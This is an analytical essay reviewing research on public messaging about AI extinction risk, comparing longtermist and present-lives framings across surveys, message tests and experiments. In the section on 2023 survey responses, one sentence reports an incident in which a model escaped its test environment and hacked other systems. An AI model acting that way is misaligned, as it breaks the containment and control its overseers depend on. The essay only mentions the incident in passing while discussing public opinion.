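Many people can see the force of the long-future argument once somebody points it out. The reminder was only a few sentences long, but it more than doubled the share who gave Parfit's answer. This is the best evidence in these studies for the long-future framing. But it concerns a moral judgment, and Schubert and colleagues didn't test whether the people who changed their answer would also rank extinction higher as a political issue. The reminder also told participants which consideration to keep in mind, and some may simply have followed that instruction.

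The utopian version would be hard to use in a campaign. Schubert and colleagues could stipulate that the future would be wonderful, but when asked what they expected, their American participants thought it would be about as good as the present. The better they thought it would be, the worse they considered extinction. A campaigner would have to persuade listeners both that AI threatens the future and that the future is worth having. One commenter told Herd that people would care more if advocates described an actual utopia. Herd answered that when he had told people they wouldn't have to work, they worried about what they would do with their time.

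People may also value humanity's survival for reasons that have little to do with the number of happy lives. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report in a conference poster, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. If that preference is common, warning that "humanity's story would end" may work better than describing the same loss as "countless people would never live", because only the second relies on listeners wanting more people to exist.

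### Important, but less urgent than healthcare

People give preventing human extinction a very high priority when researchers ask about it alone, but a lower one when they rank it against other issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans in 2022 whether reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", and 63% agreed. In March 2024 they asked another 251 Americans to rank it among eight issues. It came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

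People again disagreed widely about where to rank extinction. Its rank varied more than that of any other issue, and more than it would have if people had ranked the issues at random, so many must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom. A campaign that could find the first group would start with a much more receptive audience than one would expect from the average rank.

The low average ranking is evidence against the present-lives framing as well as the long-future one, since the question was about extinction within the next 100 years, which could kill the respondents themselves. Neither ignorance of the danger nor hopelessness easily explains the ranking. The typical American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce it at least slightly. But the typical respondent said the chance would have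 to be about 30% before preventing extinction should be the top priority. In a sample of 143 people in China, the typical estimate was 15% and the typical threshold 40%.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities by reasoning with them. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everybody in a city of a million. This made the loss of the whole world look larger, and the typical threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when people chose between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, their priorities hardly changed. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. That didn't change their priorities either, and it lowered their typical estimate of the danger from 12% to 5%.

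The difference between the control groups in these two experiments was larger than the effect of either intervention. Participants answered on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the ordinary issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction). The control group that had just read a scenario in which the entire population of the world dies averaged +0.5, while the one that had begun by estimating the likelihood of extinction averaged −0.7. This suggests that making people picture the deaths may change their priorities more than teaching them to calculate. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers didn't design this comparison and the groups took part two months apart.

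### What would people give up?

Respondents in these surveys can support spending without having to pay for it, so their answers are a poor guide to what voters would accept if they did have to pay. The 2022 participants thought that the world was spending about 2% of its income on reducing extinction risk and ought to spend 11%. Coleman and colleagues didn't ask them which taxes should rise or how much they would contribute themselves. The same people could easily have voted against a politician who proposed a tenth of that spending.

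Some evidence comes from choices with real consequences. Law and colleagues cite earlier economic games in which participants preferred smaller benefits for the present generation to larger benefits for later ones. They also report that the one in five people whose concern doesn't fall with distance donate more than others to future-oriented charities and are more willing to do mental work to raise money for them. This suggests that the minority's answers reflect more than a wish to look good. But the games and donations involve small stakes, and none of these studies measured how much people would pay to reduce the risk from AI.

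### Is humanity "not remotely" longtermist?

Herd's claim is wrong as a description of what people say. Law, Gittle and colleagues put a series of statements to their national samples, including "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time", which is very close to MacAskill's weaker definition of longtermism. Participants counted as having undiminished concern if their average score across the statements was above 75 out of 100 for people living 1,000 years from now and stayed at or above 75 for people living up to a million years from now. Between 20% and 25% met this standard. The true share is probably smaller, because it is easy to agree with noble statements, but it would have to be much smaller to justify the word "remotely".

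Herd is closer to the truth about priorities. Most people favour those alive today when they have to choose, and even a threat of extinction this century ranks below everyday problems. But his figure of twenty years looks too short, since most people's stated concern stays fairly high for several generations. He may have been describing how often people think about the future rather than how much they care about it. People who care about their grandchildren's world but seldom think about it would produce the same short-sighted politics he observed.

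He gave another reason to talk about the near term, which the surveys don't cover. In his experience, people who say that AI wouldn't kill anyone often turn out to assume that it won't be powerful within their lifetimes. A message about the far future may confirm their assumption that the problem can wait.

The evidence is more encouraging for the descendants framing. Children and grandchildren fall well within the seven generations for which most people report more than faint concern. The studies may understate the framing's appeal, because their questions cover everyone born in a 25-year period, and people presumably care more about their own grandchildren than about strangers of the same age. Law and colleagues suggest that, for about 80% of people, policies to protect the future may be most effective if advocates emphasise near-future benefits, though they leave testing this to later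 research. The descendants framing still requires listeners to look past the present generation, to which participants gave more than half of their points when they had a limited amount of concern to divide.

Warnings about humanity's long-term future seem better suited to the remaining fifth, or to settings where a speaker has time to explain them. Law and colleagues had participants imagine picking up broken glass on a hiking trail so that nobody would get hurt later, then read and reflect on arguments for caring about future people. These participants' concern extended noticeably further into the future than a comparison group's. Syropoulos (2025) reports in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries* that brief exercises also widened people's concern in a larger international study. Participants in such studies are paid to finish the exercise, but someone reading a news story about AI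 can stop after the first sentence.

A speaker who leads with the far future may also lose some trust. In experiments that Law and colleagues cite, people tended to rate someone who helped more people in the future as less moral, less trustworthy and a worse leader than someone who helped fewer people closer to the present. They also chose that person less often as a partner in economic games. The minority whose concern for others doesn't fade with distance in time reacted the opposite way, so an advocate who spends most of their time with such people could badly misjudge how the message sounds to everyone else.

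## How do people respond to longtermism when it is tested against other ideas?

In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies that come closest to directly testing the 2022 argument. They measured how much the public liked various ideas connected with effective altruism. Longtermism was the least popular idea in both of the studies that included it.

Nobody had run such a test earlier, partly because no single organisation would pay for it. The think tank's staff had privately tested many messages for organisations in the movement, usually a particular advert or name. Under their funding proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, they explained that a broad comparison would be somewhat useful to many organisations, but not useful enough for any one of them to commission. Donors on the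 site eventually paid for part of the work, and Open Philanthropy paid for the rest.

### Milder and stronger wordings

One of the pilots left out longtermism and compared moderate and more controversial descriptions of eight causes, both written by Rethink Priorities. About 1,400 American adults read one of the two descriptions of each cause, chosen at random. They then rated how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to that cause, from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). The moderate description of AI was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the more controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

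People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the size of the drop varied. It was large for farmed animals, where the controversial version called for an end to factory farming, and for the welfare of digital minds. There was no real drop for climate change or pandemics, even though the stronger pandemic description also mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. AI didn't stand out in either direction. The researchers suggest that COVID-19 may have made warnings that a pandemic could end humanity sound less alarmist. If they are right, mentioning extinction puts people off less when the danger is familiar, and the effect for AI may be smaller now than it was in 2024.

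The two AI descriptions are a poor test of the word "extinction", though, because other things changed along with it. The controversial version also dropped "research and regulation", so it no longer described what the movement would do. Neither version gave a reason for preventing extinction, and nor did the Center for AI Safety's statement.

### Is the name the problem?

In another pilot, Rethink Priorities split about 2,100 American adults into three groups. The first rated only the names of ideas, the second rated descriptions without the names, and the third saw both. This design separates dislike of a word from dislike of what it stands for. The nine ideas included effective altruism, existential risk reduction and longtermism. As a benchmark, the researchers added "positive action", a vague idea that few people would object to.

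They described longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of today's main moral priorities, and said this future was "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". This is MacAskill's weaker version of longtermism, which he had expected most people to find attractive.

Most of the names scored well below their descriptions, apparently because people who didn't know what a name meant gave a neutral answer. Longtermism scored badly as a name and, unlike almost every other idea, didn't do much better once people read what it meant, so a new name probably wouldn't make it much more popular. Respondents chose it as their least preferred idea more often than any other, and as their most preferred less often than any other.

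One comparison in this pilot closely matches the title of Alexander's post. When shown only the names, Americans liked "existential risk reduction" better than "longtermism". They also liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" better than "existential security", which means getting the risk to humanity very low and keeping it there. These results are a reason to talk about dangers rather than longtermism. They are a much weaker reason to think that AI is the best danger to talk about, because the descriptions of these ideas listed pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technology but never mentioned AI.

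### Longtermism against AI safety

The remaining pilot compared longtermism with specific causes. About 1,200 British adults read the names and descriptions of seven ideas and rated each on the same scale from 1 to 7. Rethink Priorities reported the average scores for four of them.

| Idea | Description, in short | Average liking |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Making advanced AI safe through research and regulation | 6.00 |
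| Global catastrophic risk reduction | Reducing threats to civilisation, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | Using evidence to find out where donations do the most good | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | The view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority | 4.75 |

Pandemic preparedness was level with the top two, while effective altruism and action on climate change were close to effective giving. The gap below effective giving was much larger than any gap above it. From the ratings, the researchers estimated that about 70% of people would choose effective giving over longtermism if they had to pick one. They also estimated that about 78% would rate AI safety above longtermism, but only 61% would rate AI safety above effective giving.

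Respondents also said which idea they would most like to learn more about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind, and longtermism came last again. Such interest matters more than liking to a recruiter, who needs people to keep reading. Pandemic preparedness did poorly on this question although people liked it, perhaps because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics.

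The British respondents gave longtermism an average rating of 4.75, on the positive side of the neutral point, 4. They rated every idea on the list, so many of them probably judged longtermism partly by comparing it with preventing pandemics. Someone who hears about longtermism on a podcast has no such list to compare it with. Rethink Priorities acknowledged this, and said that researchers would have to show each person only one idea to estimate how many people each idea would attract.

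The success of AI safety is also weaker evidence for the present-lives framing than it seems, because its description named no danger and it is hard to object to making a technology safe. British people could like that description and still react badly to being told that AI might kill them. The description of global catastrophic risk did just as well and is closer to the present-lives framing because it mentions threats to civilisation, but it didn't tell people that they could die either.

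Younger people in both the US and Britain liked longtermism more than older people did, but they still liked it less than the other ideas. The American pattern depends on the youngest and oldest age groups, which had few members. Younger Britons also rated effective altruism, effective giving and climate action higher than older Britons did. A recruiter at a university can expect a somewhat friendlier audience for longtermism than the national average suggests, but these results are no reason to open with it.

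### What forecasters expected

Before publishing, the researchers opened six markets on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money and the price of an answer is its estimated probability. Four of the six markets predicted the wrong outcome. Traders expected British people to prefer effective giving to both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction. They also expected more interest in learning about pandemic preparedness than about AI safety. On the market *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?*, where effective giving stood at 72%, one trader reasoned that the AI description ignored job security and sounded like putting more money into AI.

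But the traders gave a 70% chance that Americans would like the name "existential risk reduction" better than "longtermism", which was one of the two outcomes they got right. Their main mistake was to underrate AI safety and protection against catastrophes compared with charity. MacAskill had made a similar guess in 2022, when he said that a lot of people simply hated the idea of AI risk.

Six markets are only modest evidence that people who follow these debates misjudge the public. At the odds they gave, the traders should have got about four right, and if the questions had been unrelated, they would have got two or fewer about 9% of the time through bad luck. The result does fit MacAskill's warning that advocates are bad at guessing how their ideas sound to newcomers.

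### The earlier test that seemed to favour longtermism

The early message test that MacAskill cited in 2022 came from the same think tank. Longtermism and existential risk did about equally well in it, and he listed the three messages that did best. One said that the pandemic had shown how devastating unforeseen events can be, and that we must prepare for pandemics and other risks to humanity's long-term future. Another was the line about the uncomfortably high odds that your children or grandchildren will face some threat. The third said that it was important to ensure a good future for our children's children and the children of *their* children.

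People could easily like all three of MacAskill's messages and still be lukewarm about longtermism, because none of the messages depends on it. The two about descendants cover only a few generations, and Law and colleagues found that most people report fairly strong concern over that span. The pandemic message mentions the long-term future, but it begins with a disaster that all its readers had just lived through. Someone replying to MacAskill made much the same point, arguing that the first two messages were mostly about risk. MacAskill described the future in these messages as "nearer-term". The 2024 pilots tested longtermism itself, in a sentence that mentioned no children or threats, so their results don't conflict with MacAskill's.

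The tests also agree about names. In the earlier one, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, well ahead of "existential risk", so people evidently don't mind the term "long-term" when it describes risk.

The results for AI are harder to reconcile. AI came last when the earlier respondents said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, but AI safety was at the top in Britain in 2024. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had come out between the two tests and the news was full of AI. Another is that the earlier respondents were comparing AI with other disasters, such as nuclear war, while the British ones were comparing it partly with ways of giving to charity.

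Only MacAskill's summary of the earlier test seems to be public. The researchers mention the test in their Manifund proposal as an example of their work for organisations in the movement. They add that more than 80% of their projects are private commissions, many of which they can't share. Without the original, outsiders can't check how far ahead the three best messages were, or whether a plainer statement of longtermism was among the less successful ones.

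### Longtermism with no rivals

People respond better to longtermism when they hear a case for it without an alternative to compare it with. While MacAskill was planning his book, a researcher working for him ran *The long-term future: an attitude survey*, in which 403 college-educated Americans read two passages and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The first argued that future generations matter as much as we do, that society neglects them, and that we can help them through economic growth, political representation and a lower risk of extinction. Agreement averaged 5.50. The second argued for creating as many wonderful lives as possible and spreading through the galaxy, and agreement averaged 4.28.

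Commenters pointed out that the survey had no control group and that its one-sided wording would inflate agreement. The answers support this criticism. Respondents averaged 6.03 on whether we should do more to help future generations, but only 4.25 on whether they would accept taxes five percentage points higher to do it. The researcher thought the ranking of the two passages would stay the same even if the scores were inflated, which seems right. A campaigner who uses the long-future framing would do better to talk about protecting future generations than about filling the galaxy with them. When asked to choose between two equally happy civilisations, 74 respondents strongly preferred the one with a billion people in each generation, and only 34 strongly preferred the one with ten billion.

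Philosophical argument can also raise support for longtermism, though not by much. In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) ran three experiments with Americans, using a ten-minute extract from a lecture by MacAskill. In the last experiment, 844 people watched either the extract or an Oxford philosophy lecture on another subject. They then rated seven statements from 0 to 100, one of them almost identical to the description of longtermism in the 2024 pilots. The average rating was 71 among those who watched MacAskill, compared with 66 among those who watched the other lecture.

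Converted to the same scale, the British ratings were about 63 for longtermism and 83 for AI safety. The comparison is rough because one group was American and rated its agreement, while the other was British and rated its liking. Still, the two groups' scores for longtermism are close, which suggests that most people mildly approve of it whether or not they are comparing it with other ideas, and that it came last in the pilots because they approve of the other ideas much more. Ten minutes of MacAskill's arguments raised longtermism's score by about five points, a quarter of the gap between it and AI safety.

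The effects on behaviour were mixed. In an earlier experiment, Syropoulos and colleagues told participants that one of them would win $10 and could give some of it to the Long-Term Future Fund. People who had watched the lecture pledged more than a control group, and so did people who had read four pages of MacAskill's book and written a short reflection. But in the experiment with the two lectures, where participants could earn money for the fund by searching long lists of numbers, MacAskill's viewers and the other group both volunteered for about 3.4 rounds out of a possible 15.

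Later work suggests that concern for the future may partly displace concern for people closer to the listener. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, gave some participants a thought experiment adapted from MacAskill's book. When participants had a fixed amount of moral concern to divide, the exercise led them to give more to future generations and less to members of their own groups. Critics of longtermism could use that result to support their existing charge that the movement neglects people alive today.

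### What puts people off?

The description of longtermism in the 2024 pilots differed from the other descriptions in several ways. It stated a moral view, while most of the others described work that people do. It placed the benefits hundreds or thousands of years away and named no danger. The name "longtermism" ends in "-ism", which may make it sound like an ideology. Rethink Priorities raised most of these possibilities and said that only further tests could tell them apart.

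The existing results narrow the possible causes a little. The name can't be the whole problem, because people who saw only the description also rated longtermism poorly. The lack of a named danger doesn't seem to be enough to explain the poor ratings either, since effective giving and effective altruism named none and did much better. The most likely remaining causes are the great distance in time and the claim about moral priorities. The description of "existential security" included a lasting goal, that the risk to humanity should stay very low, but it began with pandemics and nuclear war, and people seem to have liked it considerably better than the name alone. So people may not object to a long-term goal if it is tied to a danger they recognise.

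People liked reducing catastrophic risks much more than longtermism. This puzzled one commenter, because many of the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe would go to later generations. But a respondent who cared only about people alive now would also want to avoid a catastrophe, so we can't tell from the ratings which lives people had in mind.

None of the three pilots compared the present-lives and long-future framings directly, because none described a single AI disaster and changed only the reason for preventing it. The researchers warned against concluding that every longtermist message would lose to one about catastrophe, and said they had the statistical power to detect only fairly large differences. Another commenter thought attacking short-term thinking might be more popular than promoting long-term thinking. A member of the research team agreed this could work as an argument, but doubted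 anyone could build a movement on it.

Follow-up work has so far focused on other questions. In 2025 the team reported on Manifund that slogans containing "doing good better" did consistently worse than other slogans for effective altruism, and that the result held in a second study. If three words can make that much difference, responses to one sentence about longtermism are weak evidence of how people would respond to other ways of presenting it. The team had also drafted a report on what respondents said about the ideas in their own words, which might show why they disliked longtermism. In its latest update, the team said its next experiments would probably compare AI with effective altruism in general.

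## Do warnings of extinction move the public more than warnings of everyday harm?

When people have to choose between messages about AI, they tend to prefer those about jobs and children and rank those about extinction last. But extinction warnings still have some effect. In large experiments, people who read headlines about AI catastrophe became somewhat more likely to think AI could cause one, with no consistent sign that they worried less about harms such as misinformation and lost jobs.

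None of these tests compared the present-lives framing with the long-future framing, because the researchers treated all talk of extinction as one kind of message. But the reason such messages persuade poorly matters for both framings. If people turn away from thoughts of their own death, the present-lives framing will put them off, and advocates might do better to talk about humanity's future. If people just find extinction implausible or remote, talking about the far future will probably persuade them even less.

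### Eighteen messages in competition

The most detailed comparison comes from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Over two days in October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

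Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk had the lowest average.

A single message can heavily affect a theme's average. One mental-health message described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, and people disliked it enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. The three messages about children all did about equally well, so we can be more confident that the theme itself appeals to people.

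### What a MaxDiff score measures

The survey used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Suppose a researcher has only six messages, one for each theme, and asks one person three questions.

| Question | Messages shown | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jobs, children, extinction, inequality | Jobs | Extinction |
| 2 | Jobs, weapons, mental health, extinction | Jobs | Mental health |
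| 3 | Children, weapons, mental health, inequality | Children | Inequality |

The simplest way to score a message is to count how often the person picked it as best, subtract how often they picked it as worst, and divide by how often they saw it. This person saw the jobs message twice and picked it as best both times, so it scores (2 − 0) ÷ 2 = 1. The children message scores 0.5 because they picked it as best once in two appearances, and the weapons message scores 0. Extinction, mental health and inequality each score −0.5 because they were picked as worst once in two appearances. The researcher then averages the scores across everyone in the survey. In the real survey, each person saw each message three or four times on average, for a total of about 3,500 appearances per message.

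Forcing people to choose between messages helps separate the good ones from the mediocre ones. A rating scale can't do this when people rate every message as very convincing, as many will.

The disadvantage is that the scores are relative. The six scores in the example add up to zero, and they always will when each message appears equally often, because every question produces one winner and one loser. Someone who found all six messages useless would get the same scores as someone who found them all deeply moving, if both put them in the same order. So a message's rank doesn't show how many people it persuaded, if any. MaxDiff also has no "before" measurement and no group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether anyone became more worried or more willing to act.

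A theme's rank also depends on the other themes tested. If Trippenbach and colleagues had replaced jobs and children with two weak themes, existential risk would have scored higher with the same wording.

### Which extinction message lost?

These results don't show whether the present-lives framing or the long-future framing did worse, because Trippenbach and colleagues combined their three existential-risk messages into one theme. The messages within each theme seem to have differed in technique, such as stating a risk, appealing to what other people think or telling a story, rather than systematically in whose lives would be lost.

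The researchers describe existential risk in ways that fit both framings. They call it a diffuse, long-term threat without "immediate personal stakes", which sounds like the long-future framing. But they also argue that people recoil from it because it reminds them of their own death, which would be a problem mainly for the present-lives framing. A message can hardly fail for both reasons at once with the same reader, because someone too frightened of dying to keep reading has noticed a personal stake.

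The paper's abstract also overstates how uniform the result was. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results section says it was worst or second-worst for most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth out of six. This exception is small, but the age group includes most of the students AI safety organisations try to recruit.

### Headlines about catastrophe

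Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings change what people think by comparing people who read one with people who didn't. They ran three experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

One experiment tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from the damage AI is already doing. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short introductory text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

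Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how much the answers of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

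| Judgment | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
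| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harm is likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harm would matter | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a single step and the rest not moving. The researchers also realised after the first experiment that their question about capability was ambiguous, since it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone could give a higher answer because they now thought catastrophe was possible, without thinking it would happen.

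There is little sign that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger June experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction.

Every group, including the one that had just read about existential threats, thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally significant if they happened. Many people probably gave every serious harm a high score, which leaves little room at the top of a ten-point scale for something far worse, or they may not have really pictured extinction. Either explanation seems more likely than that they thought carefully and decided human extinction would be about as bad as biased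 software. If respondents rate the end of humanity about the same as ordinary harms, adding trillions of future lives to the message is unlikely to have a noticeable effect.

The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, refers to warnings about a catastrophe "far off in the future", but the question about likelihood covered only the next ten years. Some people may have given existential risks a low score because they expected them later, so the result doesn't show that they dismissed the danger altogether.

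### Why both findings can be true

Warnings of extinction came last in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues but changed people's beliefs in Hoes and Gilardi's Zurich experiments. These results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message people would pick over the others, while Hoes and Gilardi asked whether people who had read a message thought differently from people who hadn't. A message can be the least popular of several and still change the beliefs of people who read it.

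Both teams found that everyday harms matter more to the public than extinction does. If warnings of extinction don't reduce concern about everyday harms, campaigners can warn of both. In 2026, Engagious found that a script that began with jobs and harm to children and built up to catastrophe appealed to both conservatives and liberals.

Messages about everyday harms don't always change minds, either. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), workers who saw an early date became only slightly more worried, and their views on government safety nets didn't significantly change. The jobs message did best of the 18 messages, but perhaps mainly because people were already worried about jobs. If so, it may get people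 to act on a concern they already have but do little to create a new one.

A longer explanation of extinction might move people more than a headline. In a pilot study by Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who are asked whether an article persuaded them can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by never asking people whether they had changed their minds.

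### From worry to a signature

We can't infer what people will do from contest results or beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about signing a petition, but their article concentrates on judgments of risk. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure action directly. In a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group said that majorities in poll after poll are worried about AI but that few of these people join campaigns. It planned to randomly assign people messages about different harms and see which made them more willing to sign a petition or join a group.

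*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives the main results of a randomised trial. According to the post, Social Change Lab ran the trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Human extinction came last on an index of willingness to act, with 14 out of 100, behind relationship harms with 38, jobs with 58 and environmental harms, which came first with 100. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

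This is stronger evidence against leading with extinction than the MaxDiff survey, because the researchers assigned the messages at random and at least one of the outcomes was a real action. But the index probably makes the gap look bigger than it was. A top score of exactly 100 suggests the researchers set the best message to 100 and scaled the others to match, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The post doesn't report how many people signed after reading about each harm. It also wrongly credits Trippenbach and colleagues with arguing that stories need a hero, so its summaries of other people's work aren't fully reliable.

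The trial also gave a different result for everyday harms. Jobs came first among the Americans but well behind the environment among the British. Trippenbach and colleagues hadn't included an environmental theme, so we don't know whether Americans would have preferred it too. An online experiment by Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, offers some evidence for the British result, since negative messages about AI and energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidising AI-based technology. The middling British score for jobs also fits what Trippenbach and colleagues noticed in focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the threat as a reason for political action.

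The LessWrong post also looks for confirmation in real campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns against the danger of extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest takes most of a day. The residents of a small town also had a specific project they could hope to stop.

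A message that gets more signatures may build support for a different law. Someone who signs because of data centres may be satisfied with cheaper electricity, and a parent worried about chatbots may want only an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which might also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that the pressure could fade once a few parental controls are introduced. For a campaigner mainly worried about extinction, a message about everyday harms is more persuasive only if the people who respond to it also come to support measures against extinction.

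### What people said in 2023

Soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, Rethink Priorities showed it to 1,101 Americans and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more. 23.4% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said that AI wasn't a threat yet. Only 8.8% said that people would always be able to control AI, and 2.9% compared the idea to science fiction.

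Many of the objections about priorities were reactions to the statement's wording, which put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People replied that AI wasn't nearly as bad as either. Some of them might have accepted a warning about AI on its own. Among younger people, 43.3% named other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people.

Most of the people who said "not yet" seem to have thought that a danger which hadn't arrived could wait. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later. Another said AI was only rewriting information. They gave these answers when most people had barely used a chatbot. The answers are harder to defend after the incident that Engagious described to its focus groups in 2026, in which a model escaped its test environment and hacked others. The share who say "not yet" could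 be quite different today.

People doubted that extinction was likely, close or more urgent than the things they already worried about. These three main objections apply to the present-lives framing at least as much as to the long-future one. People didn't complain that the statement asked them to care about the unborn, but it didn't mention the unborn. On this evidence, Alexander was right that dropping longtermism shifts the argument to the probability of dying soon, but many people weren't convinced by that argument.

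Rethink Priorities warned that people may not know why they hold their opinions, and that the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Someone who found the thought of extinction unbearable might well say it was unlikely or far off.

### Do people turn away from death?

Trippenbach and colleagues think this kind of avoidance is one of three reasons extinction messages fail. The other two are that people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic, and that people find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explanations holds for AI.

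The idea about death comes from terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They observed that humans know they will die and would be terrified if they thought about it constantly. According to the theory, people defend themselves against this terror in two stages. While death is on their minds, they suppress the thought or tell themselves death is far away. Once the thought has faded, they cling more tightly to the beliefs and groups that give their lives meaning and will outlast them.

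In a 1989 experiment by Rosenblatt and colleagues, 22 American judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Some of the judges first answered questions about their own death. They set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. The researchers concluded that the reminder of death had made the judges defend their moral values more fiercely.

*Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) pooled 277 later experiments of this kind and found an average correlation of 0.35 between being reminded of death and reacting defensively, which is fairly strong for this kind of research. But the average is probably too high, because many of the experiments were small and journals prefer to publish positive results. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated one of the classic experiments in 17 laboratories with about 1,500 participants. In the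 original, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. The effect didn't appear in the replication, even in laboratories that had followed the original researchers' advice. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned. One failed replication doesn't refute the theory, but it makes the theory a poor basis for telling campaigners what to avoid.

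Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't clearly predict that warnings about AI will fail. The judges became harsher, which might help someone campaigning against reckless companies. A reminder of death may also make people care more about the future. *It's Only a Matter of Time* (Wade-Benzoni et al., 2012) found that people normally gave less to others in the future than to others in the present, but that thinking about death reversed this. The researchers thought people wanted to leave a legacy. If that result holds up, warnings about people alive today could make listeners more receptive to warnings about the long-term future. But extinction would destroy everyone's legacy, so thinking about it may have a different effect from thinking about one's own death.

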